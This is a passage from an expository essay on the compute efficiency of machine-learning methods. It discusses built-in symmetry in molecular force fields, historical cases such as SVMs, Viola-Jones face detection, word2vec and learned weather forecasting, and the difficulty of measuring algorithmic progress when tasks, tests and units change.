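But rotational symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the last three networks in the table all have it exactly and their exponents still range from 0.173 to 0.403. Richer descriptions of geometry seem to matter at least as much. The unconstrained network was also a weak baseline. It got worse when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added layers, and they left out ordinary Transformers because their training became unstable at larger sizes. Every model had to fit on a single GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

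Larger experiments with better unconstrained networks had different results. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained PET, a Transformer-based network without built-in rotational symmetry. On a collection of drug-like and biological molecules, PET had smaller energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and smaller force errors in five. PET made three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and they infer from running speeds that the two networks needed about the same compute to train.

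*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave a Transformer only the coordinates and types of the atoms, along with the molecule's total charge and spin. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same compute. Its early layers learned to concentrate on atoms within roughly 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about the range that designers of other force fields had chosen by hand.

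*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) varied both the built-in structure and the scale of a single design. The network could be given two optional descriptions of geometry, one for angles and one for distances, that it would otherwise have to learn. The table gives results for the version with 85 million parameters, with energy errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

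| Training structures | Geometry supplied | Energy error | Force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | Yes | 1.16 | 6.88 |
| 4 million | No | 1.25 | 7.55 |
| 102 million | Yes | 0.67 | 5.10 |
| 102 million | No | 0.64 | 5.23 |

The extra descriptions reduced the 85-million-parameter network's errors on both energy and forces when it was trained on 4 million structures. With 102 million structures, they barely improved its force predictions and made its energy predictions slightly worse. The 35-million-parameter version still benefited from them on the larger dataset, so doing without them took a bigger model as well as more data. The larger network ran 3.6 times faster without them.

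Neither version had rotational symmetry built in. Qu and colleagues checked whether the network had learned the symmetry by rotating molecules and comparing the predicted forces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction, an untrained network scored 0.68 and the trained one scored 0.9999, the same as an equivariant network.

These three studies suggest that a better unconstrained network can close much of the gap. They don't refute the exponents of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, because none of them fitted curves for equivariant and unconstrained networks side by side. Brehmer and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison, with Transformers on both sides, and found that the advantage of equivariance was steady rather than growing. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, also describes the evidence as mixed and calls for more such comparisons.

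Developers have differed on whether to build symmetry into their models. The best-known case of removing it is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built in, while AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped it and learned from rotated examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend and says the main motive is to get similar performance with simpler programs and less computation. AlphaFold 3 also changed much else and covers more kinds of molecules, so its accuracy doesn't measure the effect of dropping the symmetry. Equivariant networks can also be trained at large scale. Meta trained *UMA* (2025), a family of force fields that Qu and colleagues class as equivariant, on half a billion structures.

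### Three claims about weaker assumptions

People discussing built-in structure often treat three separate claims about models with weaker assumptions as one: they need more data, they need more compute, and they get better results in the end.

The experiments best support the claim that models with less built-in structure need more data. It held for photographs, colliding objects and molecules. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) used a quite different measure, how closely a vision network's internal activity resembles recordings from primate brains, and found that networks with less built-in structure needed more training images to reach the same resemblance.

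People who know the symmetry can generate the additional data instead of collecting it, but how much they need depends on the symmetry. Bigi and colleagues estimate that a force field would need about 20,000 rotated copies to cover the orientations of an atom's surroundings finely enough. This is feasible because large datasets already contain similar arrangements at many angles. Learning that the order in which a program lists 30 neighbouring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10^32. Almost every modern force field therefore has that symmetry built in, including those that leave out rotational symmetry.

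Training on generated data may also leave a small error. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that augmentation during training wasn't enough to match the accuracy of an equivariant network. Averaging the model's predictions over transformed copies of each input did match that accuracy, but it multiplies the compute needed to run the model by the number of copies.

Building less structure into a model does not consistently raise or lower the compute it needs. Vision Transformers needed less compute than the older ResNets and about as much chip time as NFNets. The ordinary Transformer needed about 12 times more compute than the equivariant one for colliding objects, while PET probably needed about the same as eSEN. Removing an assumption gives the network more to learn, but it can also remove slow operations. The best design when data is scarce can therefore differ from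 the best design when compute is scarce.

The claim that weaker assumptions give a better final result has the least support, and it should hold only where the dropped assumption is false. Convolutional networks matched ViTs after training on 4 billion images, perhaps partly because their assumption is looser in practice than on paper. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that other parts of these networks break the symmetry that convolution assumes, and that size, data and training methods can affect how well a network learns the symmetry more than its architecture does. Molecules obey rotational symmetry exactly, so dropping that assumption can't in principle raise the limit on performance and can only make a network easier to train or faster to run.

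Locality is the clearest case of a false assumption. Many force fields let each atom interact only with others inside a fixed radius, although electric forces reach further. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) notes that if a network has a single layer and each atom receives information only from its nearest neighbours, no amount of training data will make up for the missing information. Qu and colleagues let every atom attend to every other, which remained useful with 102 million training structures, even though describing angles and distances had by then lost most of its value. On a test that pulled molecules apart or squeezed them together, their network's energy error was 10 millielectronvolts, against 110 for an eSEN network trained on the same data. The best equivariant network in the comparison, a version of UMA trained on more data,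 had an error of 32.

This improvement takes more compute for large systems. With 10,000 atoms, comparing every pair takes 10^8 comparisons in each layer, while comparing each atom with 30 neighbours takes 3 × 10^5.

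## Cases in which a cheaper method won

Some new methods used less compute than the ones they replaced. Harpy beat Hearsay-II in 1976 with about a third of the running compute, and the Transformer needed no more training compute than its predecessor in 2017. In other cases the savings were sometimes far larger, up to a factor of several hundred. The savings often applied only to training or only to running, so the two need to be counted separately.

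### Support vector machines and handwritten digits

*Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared methods for recognizing single handwritten digits, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The group's best neural networks were convolutional networks called LeNet. The newer method was the support vector machine (SVM), which members of the same group had helped develop.

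An SVM learns to separate two classes, such as eights and everything else. Of all the boundaries that would do this, it picks the one with the widest gap on either side. Only the training images nearest the boundary affect where it goes, and these are the support vectors. To classify a new image x, the program compares it with every support vector x_i:

score(x) = Σ c_i · (x_i·x)^d + constant.

The product x_i·x multiplies pixels in the same position and adds up the results. The power d lets the boundary curve, and training sets the weights c_i. The program needs one such classifier for each of the ten digits.

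| Method | Digits wrong | Training time | Time per digit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 seconds | 0.49 MB |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 seconds | 0.07 MB |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 seconds | 0.24 MB |
| SVM | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 seconds | 11 MB |

Timed on one type of workstation, a support vector machine (SVM) took about 30% less time to train than the neural network LeNet 4 and matched its accuracy, but took some 67 times as long to classify a digit. The SVM had to store about 25,000 training images of 400 pixels each, and comparing a digit with all of them took about 10 million multiplications, while LeNet 4 needed about 260,000 per digit.

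The SVM took four fewer days to train than LeNet 4 but almost two seconds longer to read each digit, so LeNet 4 had used less time overall after about 175,000 digits. Special hardware for LeNet could read 1,000 characters a second, enough to read that many digits in about three minutes. LeCun and colleagues considered training time almost irrelevant to a customer. The SVM used less compute for training, but much more overall when used to read mail.

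The result is still impressive, because the SVM contained no assumptions about images. It would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. The SVM had less built-in structure and took less time to train, but it needed more computation to run.

Christopher Burges soon found a way to replace an SVM's support vectors with a much smaller set. This reduced the work to about 650,000 multiplications per digit, within a factor of two of LeNet 5's, and kept the error at 1.1%. An SVM that matched LeNet 5's improved error of 0.8% needed about 28 million multiplications.

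SVMs nevertheless became very popular around 2000, while interest in neural networks faded. SVMs were easier to train reliably, because their training problem has a single best solution and leaves fewer settings to adjust. The compute needed to run them can't explain their popularity. Convolutional networks later returned and now hold the best results on these digits. LeCun and colleagues had expected the networks' advantage to grow with more training images. An SVM usually keeps more support vectors as its training set grows, much as a template recogniser keeps more recordings, while a network can learn from more images without getting slower to run.

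### Ruling out most of a picture early

Finding faces in a photograph is harder than reading a digit in that a face can be anywhere and of any size, so a program checks many overlapping windows. One standard test has 130 images with 507 faces and about 75 million windows, so almost none of the windows contain a face.

Around 2000, the fastest well-known face detector was a pair of neural networks by Henry Rowley, Shumeet Baluja and Takeo Kanade. A quick, less accurate network picked out candidate windows, and a slower one checked them. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) extended this idea from two stages to 38.

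Their detector measures differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One useful measurement compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter. To get these differences quickly, the program first calculates, for every pixel, the total brightness S of all the pixels above it and to its left. The total for any rectangle is then

S(bottom right) - S(top right) - S(bottom left) + S(top left).

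Summing the pixels in a rectangle takes four lookups, whether the rectangle covers ten pixels or ten thousand. A learning procedure called AdaBoost selects from more than 160,000 possible measurements. It adds one at a time, each time giving more weight to the training examples that the detector still gets wrong.

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, explain how the stages save work. The first stage makes two measurements, which take about 60 processor instructions, and throws out half of the windows without faces while keeping nearly all the faces. The second makes ten measurements on the windows that are left. If stage i makes n_i measurements and passes a share p_i of the windows it receives, the average number of measurements per window is

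n_1 + p_1·n_2 + p_1·p_2·n_3 + ...

If the second stage rejects 80% of the windows that reach it and the third makes 25 measurements, the first three stages average 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 9.5 measurements per window. The 2001 detector averaged 10 of the more than 6,000 it could make.

No single stage has to be very good. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces and 30% of the other windows, together they keep about 90% of the faces and six in a million of the other windows. To test the cascade separately from the rest of the design, Viola and Jones compared a cascade of ten stages, with 20 measurements each, to a single classifier with 200. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times faster.

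On a 700 MHz Pentium III, Viola and Jones's full detector processed a 384 × 288 pixel image in 0.067 seconds. This was about 15 times faster than the neural detector by Rowley and his colleagues and about 600 times faster than a statistical detector by Henry Schneiderman and Kanade. Accuracy was similar. With 95 false alarms on the whole test, Viola and Jones's detector found 92.9% of the faces and the neural detector found 89.2%. With only 10 false alarms, the neural detector found more, 83.2% against 76.1%. Schneiderman and Kanade's detector found 94.4% with 65 false alarms, against 92.0% for Viola and Jones's.

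Training took weeks on one workstation. If it took two weeks and the neural detector had needed no training time, the saving of almost a second per image would have offset the training time after 1.3 million images, or about a day of video at 15 frames per second.

This speed made new uses possible. The detector ran on a handheld computer at two frames per second. Deep convolutional networks have since replaced it for most purposes. They use more compute but work much better on faces that are turned away, partly hidden or badly lit. Some early convolutional detectors kept the cascade and put small networks in its first stages.

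### Word vectors without a language model

By 2013, many developers wanted neural language models only for their word vectors, the lists of numbers a model learns for its words, because they could use these in other programs. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) therefore stopped trying to build a good language model and kept only the parts needed to learn the vectors. Their method, described in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, became known as word2vec.

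Word2vec comes in two versions. CBOW predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words on each side of it. Skip-gram uses one word to predict the words around it. Neither has a hidden layer, which accounts for most of the computation in an ordinary neural language model. Both predict a word through about log2(V) yes-or-no decisions, rather than scoring all V words in the vocabulary.

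For each word of training text, the work is proportional to

- language model: N·D + N·D·H + H·log2(V)
- CBOW: N·D + D·log2(V)
- Skip-gram: C·(D + D·log2(V))

N is the number of context words, D the length of a vector, H the number of hidden units and C the greatest distance between the two words. The N·D·H term requires the most computation, and only the language model has it. One experiment used 320 million words of text, a vocabulary of 82,000, N = 8, D = H = 640 and C = 10. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the second column of the table.

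| Method | Work per word | Questions about meaning, correct | Questions about grammar, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural language model | 3.3 million | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 16,000 | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 111,000 | 55% | 59% |

The test questions are analogies, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" The program subtracts the vector for Athens from the one for Greece, adds the one for Oslo, and finds the word whose vector is nearest the result. CBOW did at least as well as the language model it was compared with and used about 1/210 of the computation, but its developers had designed the test.

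Results were similar in larger runs. A language model with vectors of length 100 took about 2,520 core-days to train on 6 billion words, and answered 50.8% of the questions correctly. Skip-gram learned vectors of length 1,000 from the same text in about 310 core-days and answered 65.6% correctly. A smaller Skip-gram model trained for two days on a single processor scored 53.8%, beating the language model with less than a thousandth of the processor time. The core counts are estimates, and spreading work over many machines wastes some processor time, so the difference in operations was probably smaller.

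But recurrent networks did better than Skip-gram on a task closer to language modelling, which was to choose a sentence's missing word from five options. A combination of recurrent networks chose correctly 55.4% of the time, compared with 48.0% for Skip-gram and 58.9% for both together. The large saving in compute therefore applies only to learning vectors. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) showed that skipping many occurrences of common words made training faster still and also improved the vectors.

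Word2vec has one vector for "bank", whether the sentence is about money or a river. From 2018, networks such as Google's BERT, a Transformer, produced a different vector for each use of a word. The larger version of BERT took on the order of 10^20 FLOP to train. By the formula above, the 6-billion-word Skip-gram model took less than 10^16. Developers again wanted a model of whole sentences, so within five years a method that used at least ten thousand times more compute had displaced word2vec in most language research.

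### Learned weather forecasts

Weather services have long made forecasts by solving physical equations on a grid. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) trained a neural network on 39 years of past weather to do the same job. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then takes its own prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps give a ten-day forecast. A simulation needs far more steps, because its calculations become unstable or inaccurate if it moves ahead more than a few minutes at a time.

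GraphCast made a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's TPU chips. HRES, the leading simulation, took about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast had smaller errors on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time. Smoothing may explain part of this advantage, because GraphCast blurs uncertain details, which lowers the average error. But GraphCast still had smaller errors on 88% of the combinations after Lam and colleagues smoothed each forecast by the amount that most reduced its error. HRES does produce more detailed forecasts, with grid points 0.1 degrees apart, compared with 0.25 for GraphCast.

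Learned forecasts have been in daily use since 2025. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs HRES, introduced its own model, AIFS, that February. According to ECMWF (2025), an AIFS forecast used about 1,000 times less energy than the simulation and was up to 20% more accurate on some measures. In July, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts, which shows the range of likely outcomes, and ECMWF (2025) reported the same energy saving. The US agency NOAA introduced learned forecasts in December. According to CBS News (2025), NOAA estimates that one 16-day forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of the older simulation.

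ECMWF's factor of 1,000 compares energy use. The reduction in operations is smaller, because chips for neural networks do more operations for the same energy. The learned ensemble also has a coarser grid, with a spacing of 31 kilometres against 9 for the simulated one. A simulation at 31 kilometres would need about (31/9)^3 ≈ 40 times less compute than one at 9, because it would have fewer grid points in both horizontal dimensions and take longer time steps. The learned ensemble can't replace the simulated one for someone who needs forecasts at 9 kilometres. A comparison at equal accuracy favours the learned ensemble more than one at equal grid spacing, because the simulation would be less accurate on a coarser grid.

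The savings also leave out training. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 chips, which is as much chip time as 1.3 million forecasts that take one minute each. If one simulated forecast takes as much compute as 330 learned ones, training took as much as 3,900 simulated forecasts. A weather service that switched to GraphCast would need almost three years to save that much compute if it made one forecast four times a day, but less than three weeks if it made an ensemble of 51 forecasts each time. Weather services can also share the training. NOAA's *Change Log* says that its main learned model is GraphCast with some further training, so NOAA didn't have to train a model from scratch.

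### The simulations behind the training data

GraphCast learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, rather than from raw measurements, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave most of the atmosphere unobserved at any moment. To make ERA5, ECMWF ran a version of its weather simulation through the past and adjusted it to fit the observations in each 12-hour period.

Simulating the 39 years of training data once, more than 14,000 days, is equivalent to running about 1,400 ten-day forecasts, although on a coarser grid than HRES uses. Producing the data took much more computation than that, because fitting the simulation to observations requires running it over the same hours repeatedly. The four weeks of training do not include this computation. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told CBS News that much of the learned models' gain in skill came from such data, and that much of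 the data came from the older simulations.

ECMWF made ERA5 for many other uses, so GraphCast's developers got it without having to run the simulations themselves. A weather service deciding what to run next year can leave out that compute, since it has already been used. But it counts if the question is whether someone could have reached GraphCast's accuracy without the older method.

Learned models still depend on the simulation after training. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that each forecast has to start from an estimate of the current weather, which learned models mostly take from the simulation's analyses. When ECMWF upgraded its simulation in May 2026, it trained AIFS further on data from the new version. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (2026) reports that this clearly helped.

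So far, learned models can replace the simulation that produces a forecast, but not the work of estimating the weather at its start. ECMWF and NOAA both run learned and simulated forecasts side by side, so their total compute has not fallen by anything like a factor of 1,000. NOAA also combines the two in a hybrid ensemble, which needs the compute of both. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that the hybrid consistently did better than either kind alone in initial tests.

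The May 2026 version of AIFS, a learned model, added ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF reports better results than the simulation on both. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running the experimental learned models it had tested earlier (ECMWF, 2026). It is still developing the simulation and plans another version for its next supercomputer (ECMWF, 2026).

### What the cheaper methods had in common

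All four methods had a fixed task and a test that allowed direct comparison with the older method, so their developers could leave out work that the task didn't require. Viola and Jones's detector stopped examining a window once it was clearly not a face, and Mikolov and colleagues dropped the parts of a language model that they didn't need for word vectors. GraphCast's developers used a lot of compute once so that each forecast would need little.

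A tight limit on the compute used to run a method mattered in two cases, face detection and weather forecasting. A face detector working on video has a fraction of a second for each image, and a weather forecast loses value with every hour of delay. For word2vec, the limit was on training time, because a language model with vectors of length 1,000 would have taken too long to train. The SVM was slow to run, so a limit on running compute was a disadvantage for it.

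Methods that used less compute were also more likely to win when existing accuracy was good enough. The fast face detector was about as accurate as the neural one, and its users gained more from speed than they would have from detecting a few more faces. Weather forecasting is different because people always want better forecasts. The learned models won partly because they were more accurate, and developers can use some of the saved compute to run larger ensembles.

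Of these cases, only weather forecasting clearly changed paradigm, from equations that people wrote to a network that learns from data. Viola and Jones's detector learned from examples, as did the neural detector it competed with, and word2vec is a simplified neural language model, so the Viola-Jones detector and word2vec were better algorithms within an existing approach. The SVM is harder to classify because it differed from a neural network in how it learned and what it stored, but both methods fitted a statistical model to labelled images.

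The weather case is also unusual because the hand-written method used so much compute. A simulation has to work through every part of the atmosphere in small steps, so a learned method could save a lot. By contrast, R1 needed only about 300 million instructions to configure a computer, and a learned replacement would have had trouble using less.

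## Measuring compute when tasks and tests change

Forecasts, face detectors and digit readers could be compared because both methods in each pair had done the same task. When the paradigm changes, they often haven't. The old method may never have been run on the new task, or may have failed at it, and the tests and units may have changed too. Researchers have still tried to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given result is falling. Anson Ho reviewed such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found that their error bars ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

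### Results the old method never reached

AlexNet, the network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, recognised images more accurately than any earlier system. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute later networks needed to match it. They did not estimate how much compute the methods before AlexNet would have needed, so their series starts just after the change of paradigm. They suspected that AlexNet's efficiency gain over those methods was larger than any gain they measured, perhaps a factor of 100 or more. They also guessed that DQN, a 2013 game-playing network, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to play Go equally well, though nobody tested this.

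Extrapolating a scaling curve can sometimes show how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the target, but not if its error levels off above that target, as it did for models that count word sequences. Hernandez and Brown say that some comparisons of this kind give "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and recommend looking at the whole scaling curve instead.

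### Tests and units that don't last

A test stops being useful once the best systems get nearly everything right. According to Hernandez and Brown, programs took 15 years to match people at reading the MNIST handwritten digits, seven years on the ImageNet photographs, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

Researchers can cover a longer period by chaining tests. Suppose method B needs a tenth of the compute that A needs on an old test, and C needs a tenth of what B needs on a harder one. Multiplying the gains gives a hundredfold improvement from A to C, but this is valid only if each gain is the same on both tests. If gains depend on scale, C might be no better than B on the old test, and A might be unable to do the harder one.

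Compute is also hard to compare because the units have changed. The speech contest of the 1970s counted machine instructions, later papers reported processor-hours, and current ones mostly use FLOP. Converting processor-hours into operations requires guessing how busy the processors were, and for the first Transformer, different guesses changed the estimate by a factor of six.

Prices depend on even more factors. In a public contest to train an image network to a fixed accuracy, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy fell only tenfold over four years. The contestants also benefited from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and fuller use of those chips.

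Even FLOP/s can be a poor guide to what a chip can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its new chip index also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### Old baskets and new baskets

Economists have a similar problem when they measure inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods. A Laspeyres index uses the basket people bought at the start of the period, and a Paasche index uses the basket they bought at the end. People tend to buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so prices usually seem to rise less, or fall more, when measured with the later basket.

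The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose an old method needs 10 units of compute to sort a letter and 10,000 to translate a page, while a new method needs 5 for the letter and 10 for the page. People mostly sorted letters when translation took so much compute, but now they mostly translate.

| Basket | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
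| Old: 1,000 letters and 1 page | 20,000 | 5,010 | 4-fold |
| New: 100 letters and 1,000 pages | 10,001,000 | 10,500 | 950-fold |

Both answers are correct. If the old method couldn't translate at all, the old basket would contain only letters and the reduction would be twofold, but the reduction calculated with the new basket would not be finite. Economists sometimes deal with a new good by estimating the price at which nobody would have bought it. The nearest equivalent for compute is the extrapolated scaling curve, which has the problems described above.

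Real estimates differ almost as much as the ones in the table. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* reports that the price of matching an earlier language model's score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score and the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, cites yearly reductions by a factor of 24.5 for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2 for another.

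The choice of basket would matter even more if a new paradigm had a much steeper scaling curve. Suppose each doubling of compute in the new paradigm improved results as much as a 1,000-fold increase did in the old one. Making the new method four times more efficient would then be equivalent to two doublings, or a millionfold increase in the old paradigm's compute. Anyone using "effective compute" would have to say which paradigm's compute they meant.

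### Record compute and a fixed image score

Epoch AI's 2022 survey of notable learning systems is a record comparison, so it does not hold performance fixed. Its trend before 2010 is based on only 19 systems over almost sixty years, and its estimate of the doubling time for training compute in that period ranges from 17 to 29 months.

In an update with data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown four to five times a year since 2010. The rate depends on which systems are included. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. For the ten largest systems at any time, growth after about 2018 was 4.2-fold a year without two versions of AlphaGo and 3.3-fold with them.

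To compare networks at the same performance, Hernandez and Brown trained each one until its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the ImageNet test images, matching AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass used half as much compute.

The result still depended on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For the newer networks, a smoother learning rate schedule often improved the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy. The count also covers only one training run per network, so it excludes the compute EfficientNet's developers used in an automated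 search for a good design.

### Fitting a trend to published language models

Ho and colleagues used a statistical model instead of new training runs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* they collected over 200 published results on two standard texts and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/(q_N·N)^α + B/(q_D·D)^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The factors q_N and q_D represent better methods, and both grow exponentially over time. By this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Over eleven years, halving every 22 months would be a 64-fold gain, and halving every two months would be a gain of about 7 × 10^19. The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain corresponds to halving about every nine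 months.

Another problem, which Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that the formula assumes everyone has equally good methods in a given year. If developers with better methods also use more text, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress. If they use less, because they can already beat competitors without using more, the fit overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between text and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was -0.5.

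Whitfill also compared the fitted exponent for text, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that kept the method fixed. The estimated rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. If progress were nine times slower throughout, the total gain would be about threefold (22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3) instead of 22,000-fold.

That seems too low. Gundlach and colleagues found in direct experiments that just replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer gave an almost eightfold gain, even in small models. Whitfill calls the correction a first-pass estimate, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. But Ho accepted in 2026 that the criticism might be "devastating" for the original estimate. His best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That estimate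 covers all training, including the stages after a model has learned from general text.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead measures performance by a model's score on an index that combines several tests. It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls about 60-fold a year.

### The price of a fixed score

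Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the cost of running a model to get a given score fell about 13-fold a year from 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats one of Roodman's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question.

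These are prices, so they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) say that these prices fell six times faster than the price of compute. On a logarithmic scale, this means compute became about 1.5 times cheaper a year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a smaller gain from better methods, about threefold a year. They divided out hardware prices and used only open models to limit the effect of competition. Neither estimate includes the compute used to train the models.

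### Architecture, data and hardware tuning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that estimates like these combine very different kinds of changes. He puts improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, at probably less than tenfold in total. That excludes further gains from techniques for handling long texts, which he doesn't know how to quantify.

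Tuning programs to particular chips saves money without reducing FLOP, but the gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its maximum speed. Byrnes also thinks that people count some of these gains twice. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Counting that recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in methods, and also counting all the new chips as growth in compute, would exaggerate the total gain.

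His main example is nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests a rough way to account for the 600-fold difference:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Fewer FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | No |
| Better learning methods | 5 | Yes |
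| Tuning to the hardware | 2.5 | No |
| Better training data | 8 | Yes |

If this is right, compute fell about 40-fold. But the factors are guesses chosen to fit the total. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes the savings on an earlier copy of GPT-2, which cost $672 in 2024, to a factor of 10 from hardware prices, 3 from fewer FLOP and about 2.25 from the rest. Hardware can't have become ten times cheaper in five years and only six times cheaper in seven, so at least one of the hardware factors is wrong.

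Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly by training models with different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training data varied, they couldn't compare the models by their loss on one fixed text, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, changing from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, while changing the model design reduced it 3.7-fold.

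Multiplying the two gives 44, but the measured gain from changing both was only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Either the savings overlapped or the measurements were too noisy to combine this way. Patel and Han also warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text too. Some design changes mainly made larger training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

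Other evidence suggests that data has a large effect. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument, though it noted that changes in methods seemed to be contributing more again. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests by NVIDIA in which models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, had average scores ranging from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on which collection of web text they used. That difference was larger than the gain from the new kind of layer the paper tested. If a new paradigm arrives together with better data, comparing it with old results will overstate how much the new method contributed.

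### Compute that moves to another stage

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. But it needed BERT as a teacher, so training both from scratch would have taken 103% of BERT's compute. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, since small models improve whenever their teachers do. That saving is real, but it depends on developers continuing to train larger models.

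Reasoning models move compute from training to running. Developers train them to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated that a model would have needed about ten times as much ordinary training compute to match its reasoning version, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training itself probably took less than 20% more compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from this training and half from longer answers. Some tests, such as guessing where someone took a photograph, showed hardly any gain.

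The tenfold gain leaves out the compute for the longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and extended reasoning multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Suppose the original model takes T operations to train and r to answer a question. A reasoning version might take 1.2T to train and 30r per answer. An ordinary model with ten times the training compute would be about 3.2 times larger, so it would take 10T to train and 3.2r per answer. After Q questions, the two have used the same total when

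1.2T + 30rQ = 10T + 3.2rQ, or rQ ≈ 0.33T.

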